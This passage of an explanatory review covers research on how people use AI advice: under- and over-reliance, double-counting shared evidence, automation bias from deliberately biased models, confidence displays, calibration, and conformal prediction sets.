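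In their fact-checking experiment, where members of the public judged whether statements were true with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Agarwal and colleagues found quite different weights: b = 0.8 and c = 1.6. The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly its proper weight but greatly overrated their own evidence. This is what the two sets of weights imply for four cases, assuming separate evidence and an even base rate:

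| AI says | Person's own view | Ideal answer | Radiologists' weights | Fact-checkers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

In the first case, both groups would say "probably no" when the ideal answer is "probably yes". The second case shows that the groups differ, though the first alone would suggest that both distrust the AI. A person with no view of their own should adopt the AI's 0.9, which the fact-checkers nearly do and the radiologists don't. In the third case, the AI's prediction adds no information, but the fact-checkers still go from mild doubt to strong doubt.

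Other results from the fact-checkers also suggest overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that perfect use of the same information would raise accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only the overconfidence would raise it by 1.7 points, and correcting only the neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Telling the fact-checkers that the AI is reliable would therefore do little good, though it might help the radiologists.

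Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is a guess based on two groups that also differed in task, AI and pay. The two studies also measured a person's "own view" differently. For the radiologists, it was the probability they reported without the AI, so it already included any overconfidence, which would not push c above 1. For the fact-checkers, the researchers first converted each report into a calibrated probability, so overconfidence showed up in c. The radiologists' results held up when the researchers corrected the reports for calibration, so the difference in measurement probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, but it is a reason not to compare the two values of c too closely.

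### Counting the same evidence twice

Underweighting an AI can't explain why its advice sometimes did harm. In the first row of the table, the person starts at 0.2 and should end at 0.69. With c at 1, any weight on the AI between 0 and 1 gives an answer between the two. A person who only underweights the AI moves too little but always in the right direction, so the advice should still help on balance.

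The radiologists must have been making a second mistake, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that they were counting the same evidence twice. The radiologist and the AI looked at the same X-ray, so much of their evidence overlapped. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on the lung and estimates the probability of disease at 0.6, while the AI estimates it at 0.4. On its own, the AI's estimate points towards disease, because it is twice the base rate. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the AI's lower estimate from the same X-ray is mildly reassuring. If past records show that half of the patients with this pair of scores have the disease, the radiologist should lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.5.

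A person who treats the AI's 0.4 as entirely new evidence and gives it full weight raises their estimate to 0.8. With the radiologists' actual weights, the estimate is 0.65. The low weight on the AI makes the error smaller, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

The same thing happened in the experiment. When the AI's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than radiologists who didn't, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered theirs. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by whether the theory predicted that the AI would help or hurt someone who double-counts. With the AI, the average distance from the panel's answer fell by 0.095 in the cases where it was predicted to help and rose by 0.042 in the cases where it was predicted to hurt. The average distance across the whole experiment was 0.22. A reasoner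 who allowed for the overlap would have gained in both groups.

The model with double-counting also fitted the data much better than two alternatives without it. Estimates of b were 0.25 and 0.53 in the alternatives, so the estimated neglect depends somewhat on the model, but in all three, radiologists give the AI less weight than their own opinion.

### Following advice that is wrong

In the studies described so far, the AI was reasonably accurate, and people mostly erred by using it too little. Other researchers have deliberately given people bad advice to see whether they would notice.

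*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked on two cases without AI, three with an ordinary AI model, and three with a model the researchers had made systematically biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the AI's predictions.

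The ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided score. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. By a rough calculation from these figures, the AI's help would do more harm than good if its predictions were biased for more than about 28% of patients. A hospital would hopefully notice a bias that common, but a rarer one could seriously harm the patients it affects even while average accuracy still improved.

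Explanations did not stop biased AI from misleading clinicians, even when they revealed what was wrong with the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations showed that the model used features irrelevant to a patient's lung condition, such as low bone density. To benefit, a clinician would have had to notice the area the explanation highlighted, recognise that it was irrelevant, and discard the prediction.

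Training doctors in AI doesn't seem to stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and the group whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm.

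People may be bad at resisting wrong advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI.

### Trying less hard

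One reason people miss an AI's errors is that they stop looking for them. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains why with a simple model. A recruiter can accept the AI's suggestion or check the application. Checking always gives the right answer but takes effort. Suppose the recruiter will check only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 0.1. If the AI leaves the recruiter 85% sure about every candidate, checking adds 0.15, so the recruiter checks all 100 applications and gets 100 right. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 95% sure, checking adds only 0.05, so the recruiter stops checking and gets 95 right.

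In this model, a better AI can lead to worse decisions even though the recruiter behaves sensibly. Counting effort, the recruiter is better off with the better AI (0.95 per application against 0.90), but an employer who cares only about the decisions is not. The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking always works, which Dell'Acqua makes for simplicity.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured people's mathematical ability, so there was a right answer about who was good enough at maths. Recruiters worked with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a near-perfect one. They knew how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback on 12 applications before the 32 that counted.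 Leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, the results were:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. But those with the better AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better AI making them lazy. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, did not differ significantly.

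The evidence that this led to worse decisions is thin. The one-point difference in right decisions between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim rests on a ten-point score that also reflects the recruiters' confidence, and the difference on that score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this difference would replicate. Collins also notes that the instructions for the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. For example, they described one AI as having performed "very well" and the other only "well", so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to.

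Collins's main objection is that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI lost much more by overruling it when it was right than by not paying attention. They scored 74%, but would have scored 85% by following it every time. In Collins's view, they should have relied on the AI more.

The fact-checkers also made less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that, when the AI was confident a statement was false, seeing its probability made people's own evidence, taken alone, 2.7 percentage points less likely to give the right answer. Across all statements, the loss was about 0.1 points, which could not be distinguished from zero. People do seem to make less effort when an AI is confident, but in these two experiments this reduced accuracy only slightly and saved some time.

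### How the same people make both mistakes

A single fixed habit can produce both over-reliance and under-reliance. If the base rate is even, the person's evidence is separate from the AI's, and the AI gives a probability of 0.9, an ideal reasoner would answer "yes" unless their own probability was below 0.1. Someone using the radiologists' weights from earlier would answer "yes" only if their own probability was above 0.34.

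A radiologist whose own estimate is 0.25 therefore says "no". When the AI is right, as it usually is in such cases, this is under-reliance. A radiologist whose own estimate is 0.4 switches to "yes", which is over-reliance if the AI is wrong. Neither radiologist has judged whether the AI is likely to be wrong about this patient. Both gave its prediction the same weight, and their answers differed because their initial estimates did.

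This also explains why a general change in trust only reduces one error by increasing the other. A larger b would make the first radiologist switch, which is usually right, but it would also make more people follow the AI when it is wrong. If the AI is calibrated, raising b is still worthwhile up to b = 1. If the AI is biased against a group of patients, as in Jabbour's experiment, a prediction of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance for them, and the right weight for those patients might be close to zero. People can apply that weight only if they have some way to tell which patients are affected.

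Whether an experiment finds over-reliance or under-reliance depends partly on how accurate its AI advice is. Half of the AI predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians came from a biased model, so the clinicians had many chances to follow wrong advice. Dell'Acqua's AI made almost no mistakes, so under-reliance was practically the only possible error. Recruiters who were told that this AI was right more than 99% of the time still overruled it in about 15% of cases. Such results show how people respond to good or bad advice. To know which fault does more harm in practice, an organisation also has to know how often its own AI is wrong.

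### What expertise changes

Experts seem to be better at resisting wrong advice, but it still often misleads them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. The AI's suggested rating was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so an evaluation that used only good advice would have missed most of the benefit of experience.

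People who habitually think for themselves benefit less from good advice. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the near-perfect AI raised the accuracy of recruiters with little experience by 16.8 percentage points and that of experienced recruiters by 10.9. With the 75% AI, experienced recruiters gained more, at 3.1 points compared with 0.4 for those with little experience. These comparisons split a small sample and rely on recruiters' own ratings of their experience, and both differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. But the pattern makes sense if experienced people overrule an AI more often, whether or not it is right.

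If so, experience should have no consistent effect on how much people gain from an AI overall, because experienced people are hurt less by its errors but also helped less by its correct predictions, and the two effects offset each other. The larger datasets roughly fit this. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference. Among the chest radiologists, 48% became more accurate with the AI's help, and Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. However, radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more. This fits the log-odds model, since people need to know how reliable their own opinion is to give the AI's the right weight.

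## Showing a probability or confidence score

To give an AI's advice the right weight, people need to know roughly how likely it is to be right about the case at hand. The simplest way to tell them is to show the system's own estimate beside its prediction. Some systems show a probability, which is the chance of the event, such as a 30% chance of cancer. Others show a confidence score, which is the chance that the system's answer is correct. In a yes-or-no task the two give the same information, because a 30% chance of cancer is the same as 70% confidence in "no cancer".

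People can use the score to decide which cases to check, since a prediction with 55% confidence is much more likely to be wrong than one with 95%. They can also weigh how bad each kind of error would be for them. After seeing a score of 0.3, Anna, whose threshold is 0.1, could correctly choose a biopsy, and Ben, whose threshold is 0.5, could correctly decline one. A recommendation to have a biopsy, without the score, would be wrong for Ben.

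### A probability or a plain recommendation

Some of the best evidence that ordinary people can use a probability comes from studies of weather forecasts that didn't involve AI. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) describes the task in detail and analyses data from 284 participants.

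On each of 120 imaginary winter nights, participants could pay $1,000 to salt the roads. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting on a mild night wastes $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night costs $5,000 more than salting would have. Salting is therefore the better choice when the chance of freezing is above 1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000), or about 17%. Participants earned real money if they managed their budget well.

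Everyone saw the forecast temperature, and one group saw only that. Other groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, or a recommendation on whether to salt. The recommendation came from an imaginary computer system that applied the 17% threshold, so anyone who always followed the recommendation would have made the best available choice every night.

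People who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions than people who saw only the temperature. Joslyn and LeClerc found that a recommendation alone did not improve decisions, and that people did best when they saw it with a probability. The recommendation was always the best choice, so people who did badly with it must have overruled it. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents similarly ignored mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008.

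For half of the nights, the researchers doubled the typical forecast error but kept the forecast temperatures the same. This raised the average chance of freezing from about 25% to 36%. The chance was never below 26% on any of these nights, so salting was always the better choice. People who saw only the temperature had to learn about the higher risk from experience, while those who saw probabilities could see it in the forecast. The larger errors harmed decisions less when people saw probabilities.

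All participants had the same costs, so one recommendation could suit everybody. Real users' costs often differ, as Anna's and Ben's did. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) suggests that probabilities could help users with different tolerances for risk. But the participants also knew their exact costs and saw the outcome after every decision. A patient who must choose once, without knowing how bad each mistake would be, may find a probability harder to use.

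### Why knowing when to doubt the AI may not help

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of confidence scores from an AI. They asked 72 people to judge whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. Participants first gave their own answer, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of the participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

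People who saw the confidence scores switched to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them switched about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, meaning that people rely on the AI more when it is more likely to be right. But showing the scores did not make the final decisions more accurate.

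This happened because the AI and the participants found the same cases difficult. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every level of its confidence. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 confident cases right and 55 of 100 doubtful ones, while a person gets 80 and 50. If the person follows the AI only when it is confident, they get 95 + 50 = 145 right, but always following it gives 150. If the person could get 65 of the doubtful cases right, following the AI only when it is confident would give 160. A score can help people find the AI's likely errors, but to correct them people need information the AI lacks or better judgement.

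Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants this kind of advantage by training a second AI without data on marital status, which the participants could still see. The change made no significant difference, perhaps because the second AI was nearly as accurate as the original (83% compared with 84% in a separate test). The experiment was small, with nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

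### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found a small gain in a larger experiment with a similar task. They asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of them, or 80%. Some participants also saw this accuracy rate, some saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and some saw how accurate the AI was for similar people.

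To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a separate model to predict where the AI would make mistakes. This model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. Participants then saw the share of that person's group that the AI had classified correctly, next to its overall accuracy. The results were:

| What participants saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
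| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. Both also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points above the AI's 80%, but with only about 50 people per group, this is weak evidence of complementarity.

Overall accuracy is the same number in every case, so showing it can change how much people trust the AI in general, but it can't help them choose which predictions to follow. In this experiment, showing it raised the odds that people followed the AI by about a third, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, although the increase for wrong predictions could be due to chance. Showing confidence scores and showing the AI's accuracy for similar people each roughly doubled the odds that people followed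 right predictions, and neither raised the odds that they followed wrong ones overall.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Wang and several of the same researchers, presents this experiment to doctors as evidence for showing an AI's accuracy on similar past cases. But confidence scores worked at least as well in the experiment. The results support giving people information that varies from case to case, but don't show which kind is better. Accuracy on similar cases may still be safer to show when a system's confidence scores are unreliable, because it comes from counting right and wrong predictions.

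### Percentages, frequencies and ranges

A 15% chance can also be shown as a frequency, such as "15 out of 100 days like this". LeClerc suggests this might be easier to understand because people learn how common things are by counting cases, and because a probability for a single event is an odd idea. But frequencies could also make people overestimate a risk. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI and made them less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed. Zhang and colleagues used frequencies for everyone who saw a score, so their experiment can't show whether percentages would have worked less well.

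When the prediction is a quantity, such as the number of nurses a ward will need, designers often show a range around it. Rollwagen and colleagues tested this with nurses and shift planners, using ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Participants often misread the ranges and became less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not when it comes from misunderstanding the display.

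It also matters which event the number describes. "85% confident: no cancer" means a 15% chance of cancer, which is above Anna's threshold, but a doctor may still find it reassuring. When one mistake is much worse than the other, it is probably safer to show the probability of the event people are trying to prevent. A three-colour signal or a phrase such as "probably benign" is simpler than a number, but people cannot compare it with a threshold such as 10%.

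### Probabilities or explanations

People who doubt a prediction still have to find a better answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether probabilities or explanations help more with this. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing piece of a pattern. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, an entrance exam for US law schools. The researchers chose each person's ten questions so that the AI was right about six of them.

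On the visual puzzles, people scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI. The highest score came from the group that saw the AI's probability for every possible answer, but the differences between the types of help were small enough to be chance. The logic questions gave a much clearer result:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
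|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors than people who saw only its answer, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Only people who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI's 60% accuracy.

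This is an exception to the earlier evidence that explanations add little, probably because readers can check each step of a logical argument against the question. A probability of 55% gives them reason to be careful but doesn't help them find the mistake. Explanations of the visual puzzles, which made people more confident but not more accurate in another of Cohen's experiments, may have been harder to check.

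Each condition had only 20 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The choice of questions may also have biased the results against the probabilities. If researchers pick questions because the AI gets them wrong, a score that is calibrated across all questions can be far too high on the chosen ones.

### Responding to differences that mean nothing

People can also see a sign of reliability where there is none. In an experiment on used-car prices, Mishra and colleagues tested an AI that combined an assessment of a car's photos with an assessment of its specifications. Some of the 240 participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

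When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. People therefore took agreement as a sign of high confidence without taking disagreement as a sign of low confidence. Agreement probably does mean higher accuracy in many real systems, so relying on it may often be sensible. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

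Experts in a field experiment seem to have responded much less to meaningless differences in scores. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective US university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict which applicants the university would admit. They used the same method for both, but trained one on one year of past applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73.2% of applicants.

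Lee and colleagues chose at random which model's score admissions officers would see for each of 19,545 applications. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects. They conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which model the university used.

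The true effect could be large enough to matter to applicants. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an increase of one point would raise their chances by about a quarter.

It is also unclear whether the officers were good at ignoring noise or ignored the scores altogether. They admitted applicants with high scores more often, but that would happen even if nobody looked at the scores, because the models were trained to predict admission. The officers saw one score with no indication of its uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether a confidence display would have improved their decisions. Admissions decisions also rarely have a single right answer to compare them with.

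### Scores that are too high or too low

A misleading confidence score can lead even an ideal reasoner who believes it to the wrong answer. Suppose a person puts the chance of an event at 0.3, an AI with separate evidence puts it at 0.9, and the base rate is even. Multiplying the odds gives a combined probability of 0.79, so the person should answer "yes". If the display is underconfident and shows 0.6 instead, the same calculation gives 0.39, and the person would answer "no". An overconfident display causes the opposite error. If the AI's evidence supports only 0.6 but the display shows 0.9, the person answers "yes" when they should answer "no".

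Behzad and colleagues built some overconfident predictions into their income experiment. For half of the AI's eight mistakes, the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were appropriately low. For the other half, both were misleadingly high. Compared with showing only the prediction, these displays changed the odds that people followed the AI's mistakes as follows:

| Added information | Mistakes with a low score | Mistakes with a high score |
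|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 39% lower | 2.8 times as high |
| Accuracy for similar people | 45% lower | 1.9 times as high |

People who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow its confident mistakes than people who saw only the prediction. The increase was smaller than with confidence scores, but not significantly so. These results don't support the claim in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that accuracy on similar cases is especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. Both displays improved people's overall accuracy because only 4 of the 40 predictions were confidently wrong. With many more such errors, the displays could have reduced it.

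Since people don't weigh advice perfectly, a miscalibrated score can sometimes improve their decisions. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues that found this in some situations. The log-odds model shows how it could happen. Suppose a person gives the AI half the weight it deserves. A calibrated probability of 0.75 has odds of 3, but this person responds as if the odds were about 1.7. If the system displays 0.9 instead, the odds are 9, and the person responds as if they were 3, the correct odds.

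The same exaggeration would mislead anyone who takes the AI's score at face value, and it would make the score useless for applying a cost threshold. People who noticed that "90%" predictions came true only 75% of the time would probably start to discount them. An organisation that wants people to rely on its AI more would do better to fix the cause of their distrust.

### When calibration is not enough

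Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove that a perfectly calibrated score can prevent sensible people from making the best decisions. They call a decision rule monotone if greater confidence, from either the person or the AI, never makes the person less likely to act. Most people would consider any other rule irrational, such as one where a doctor orders a biopsy at one level of suspicion but not at a higher one, given the same AI score.

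Consider 150 patients. Before seeing the AI's score, a doctor records either low or high suspicion of cancer:

| AI's score | Doctor's suspicion | Patients | Patients with cancer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Low | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.1 | High | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.6 | Low | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 0.6 | High | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The AI is calibrated, since 10 of the 100 patients with a score of 0.1 have cancer, as do 30 of the 50 with a score of 0.6. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because cancer is more common among the patients the doctor strongly suspects of having it (13 of 40, or 33%) than among the rest (27 of 110, or 25%). But among patients with a score of 0.6, cancer is much more common in those the doctor suspects less. This could happen if harmless scars look suspicious to both the doctor and the AI, while the AI also detects small tumours that the doctor can't see.

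If both mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to do a biopsy only on patients with a score of 0.6 and low suspicion, which is right for 126 patients. But this rule isn't monotone, because it calls for a biopsy at low suspicion and not at high suspicion. The best monotone rule is to do a biopsy on everyone with a score of 0.6, which is right for 120 patients. The AI alone would make the same decisions, so the doctor's information doesn't improve them.

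To measure this problem, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez look for cases where the event becomes less common even though neither the AI's score nor the person's confidence has fallen. The largest such drop is the maximum alignment error:

**alignment error = largest value of P(event given a and h) − P(event given a′ and h′), where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′**

Here a and a′ are AI scores, and h and h′ are levels of the person's own confidence. In the example, the largest drop is from 90% to 40%, so the error is 0.5. If the error is no larger than some number α (alpha), there is always a monotone rule whose average loss, compared with the best possible rule, is at most:

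**α × (C(wrong inaction) + 1.5 × C(wrong action))**

A monotone rule can be as good as any other when there is no alignment error. With an error of 0.02 and the earlier costs of 9 for a missed cancer and 1 for a needless biopsy, the loss is at most 0.02 × 10.5 = 0.21 units per patient, and it may be much smaller.

One remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would use past cases to replace the score of 0.6 with 0.9 when the doctor's suspicion was low and 0.4 when it was high. A doctor who then ordered a biopsy above 0.5 would be right about all 126 patients. The doctor has to record their suspicion before the system shows the score, and the system needs enough past cases at each level of suspicion. The new score already combines the doctor's opinion with the AI's prediction, but the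 doctor can still consider how bad an unnecessary biopsy or a missed diagnosis would be for the patient, or any evidence that the recorded suspicion left out.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of this problem in existing data from 471 people who had worked with an AI on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising US cities and predicting income. The city task had the smallest alignment error, and it was the only one where people with the AI distinguished right from wrong answers better than the AI alone. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that alignment was the reason.

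*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea more directly with a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers controlled which cards people saw, to vary how well people's own impressions fitted the AI's score. In the poorly aligned group, piles with more red cards than the AI's score implied looked blacker than they were, and piles with fewer looked redder. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, and 0.06 and 0.10 in two others.

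When people's first guess was the less likely colour, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the likelier colour at least 15 percentage points more often. The theorem explains little of this gap, because the best monotone rule would have scored almost the same in every group. The misleading cards may have made it harder for people to tell when to trust the AI.

A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same misleading way, but with AI scores that the researchers recalibrated for each level of human confidence. This tests the remedy more fairly because only the scores changed. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people chose the more likely colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was the more likely colour, but weak when it wasn't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger improvement with more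 past data and finer adjustments.

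## Prediction sets: giving people a short list of possible answers

A confidence score helps people decide whether to trust an answer, but someone who doubts the answer still has to think of a better one. A prediction set offers alternatives when the prediction is uncertain. For a clear photo of a rash, the set might contain only eczema, and for a blurry one it might contain eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. Most researchers build these sets with conformal prediction, a method that can turn the output of almost any model into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

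### How conformal prediction works

The designer first chooses an error rate, α (alpha). An α of 0.2 means that the sets should contain the right answer at least 80% of the time. The designer also needs some calibration cases, which are past cases with known answers that the model didn't see in training. If there are m of them, the steps are:

1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the model gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
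2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and calculate (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The score at that position is the cutoff.
3. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way, and keep each label that scores no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose nine calibration cases have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.33, 0.42, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. With α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.75. A label therefore stays if its probability is at least 0.25:

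| Probabilities for three labels | Labels in the set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | The first |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | The first two |
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | All three |

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. Eight of those places are at or below the cutoff, so the set contains the true label 80% of the time.

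This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated or poor. A poor model gives the correct labels low probabilities on the calibration cases, which raises the cutoff and makes the sets longer. With too few calibration cases, the method can't rule out any labels. For example, with nine cases and a target of 95%, the cutoff would have to be the tenth-lowest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so every set must include every label.

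### Coverage is an average

An 80% guarantee is an average over all cases, so some sets can have a much lower chance of containing the right answer. Suppose a hospital sees 900 patients with common conditions and 100 with rare ones. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 765 of the first group (85%) and 35 of the second (35%), they cover 800 of the 1,000 patients, which meets the guarantee. But 65 of the 100 patients with rare conditions get a list without the right diagnosis.

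Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe these sets as measuring uncertainty for an individual patient. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual without further assumptions about the data. Designers can aim for the same coverage in each of several chosen groups, such as age bands, but this requires more calibration cases.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the designer might have collected, so an unlucky sample can put the cutoff too low. In the example with nine scores, there is about a 20% chance that the sets will cover less than 70% of future cases, because that is the chance that at least eight of the nine scores come from the lowest 70% of all possible scores. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*,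 where they used a model to sort images of colon tissue into nine types. They aimed for 90% coverage, but 19% of their attempts with ten calibration images produced sets with less than 85% coverage, while none did with 200 images. A hospital that calibrates its system once and then uses it for years needs far more than nine or ten cases.

### Sets compared with lists of three

A simpler way to offer alternatives is to always show the model's three most likely answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lists that vary in length are more useful. Each of 450 people did one of three tasks: naming which of 20 kinds of object was in a photo taken from an odd angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed, or deciding which of ten types of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence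 referred to.

For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the sets to contain the right answer as often as the lists of three did, and told people how often that was. On the test cases, the sets had slightly lower coverage, but they were much shorter:

| Task | AI's top answer right | Top three contain the answer | Set contains the answer | Average labels in set |
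|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three answers on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The conformal sets did not consistently save time.

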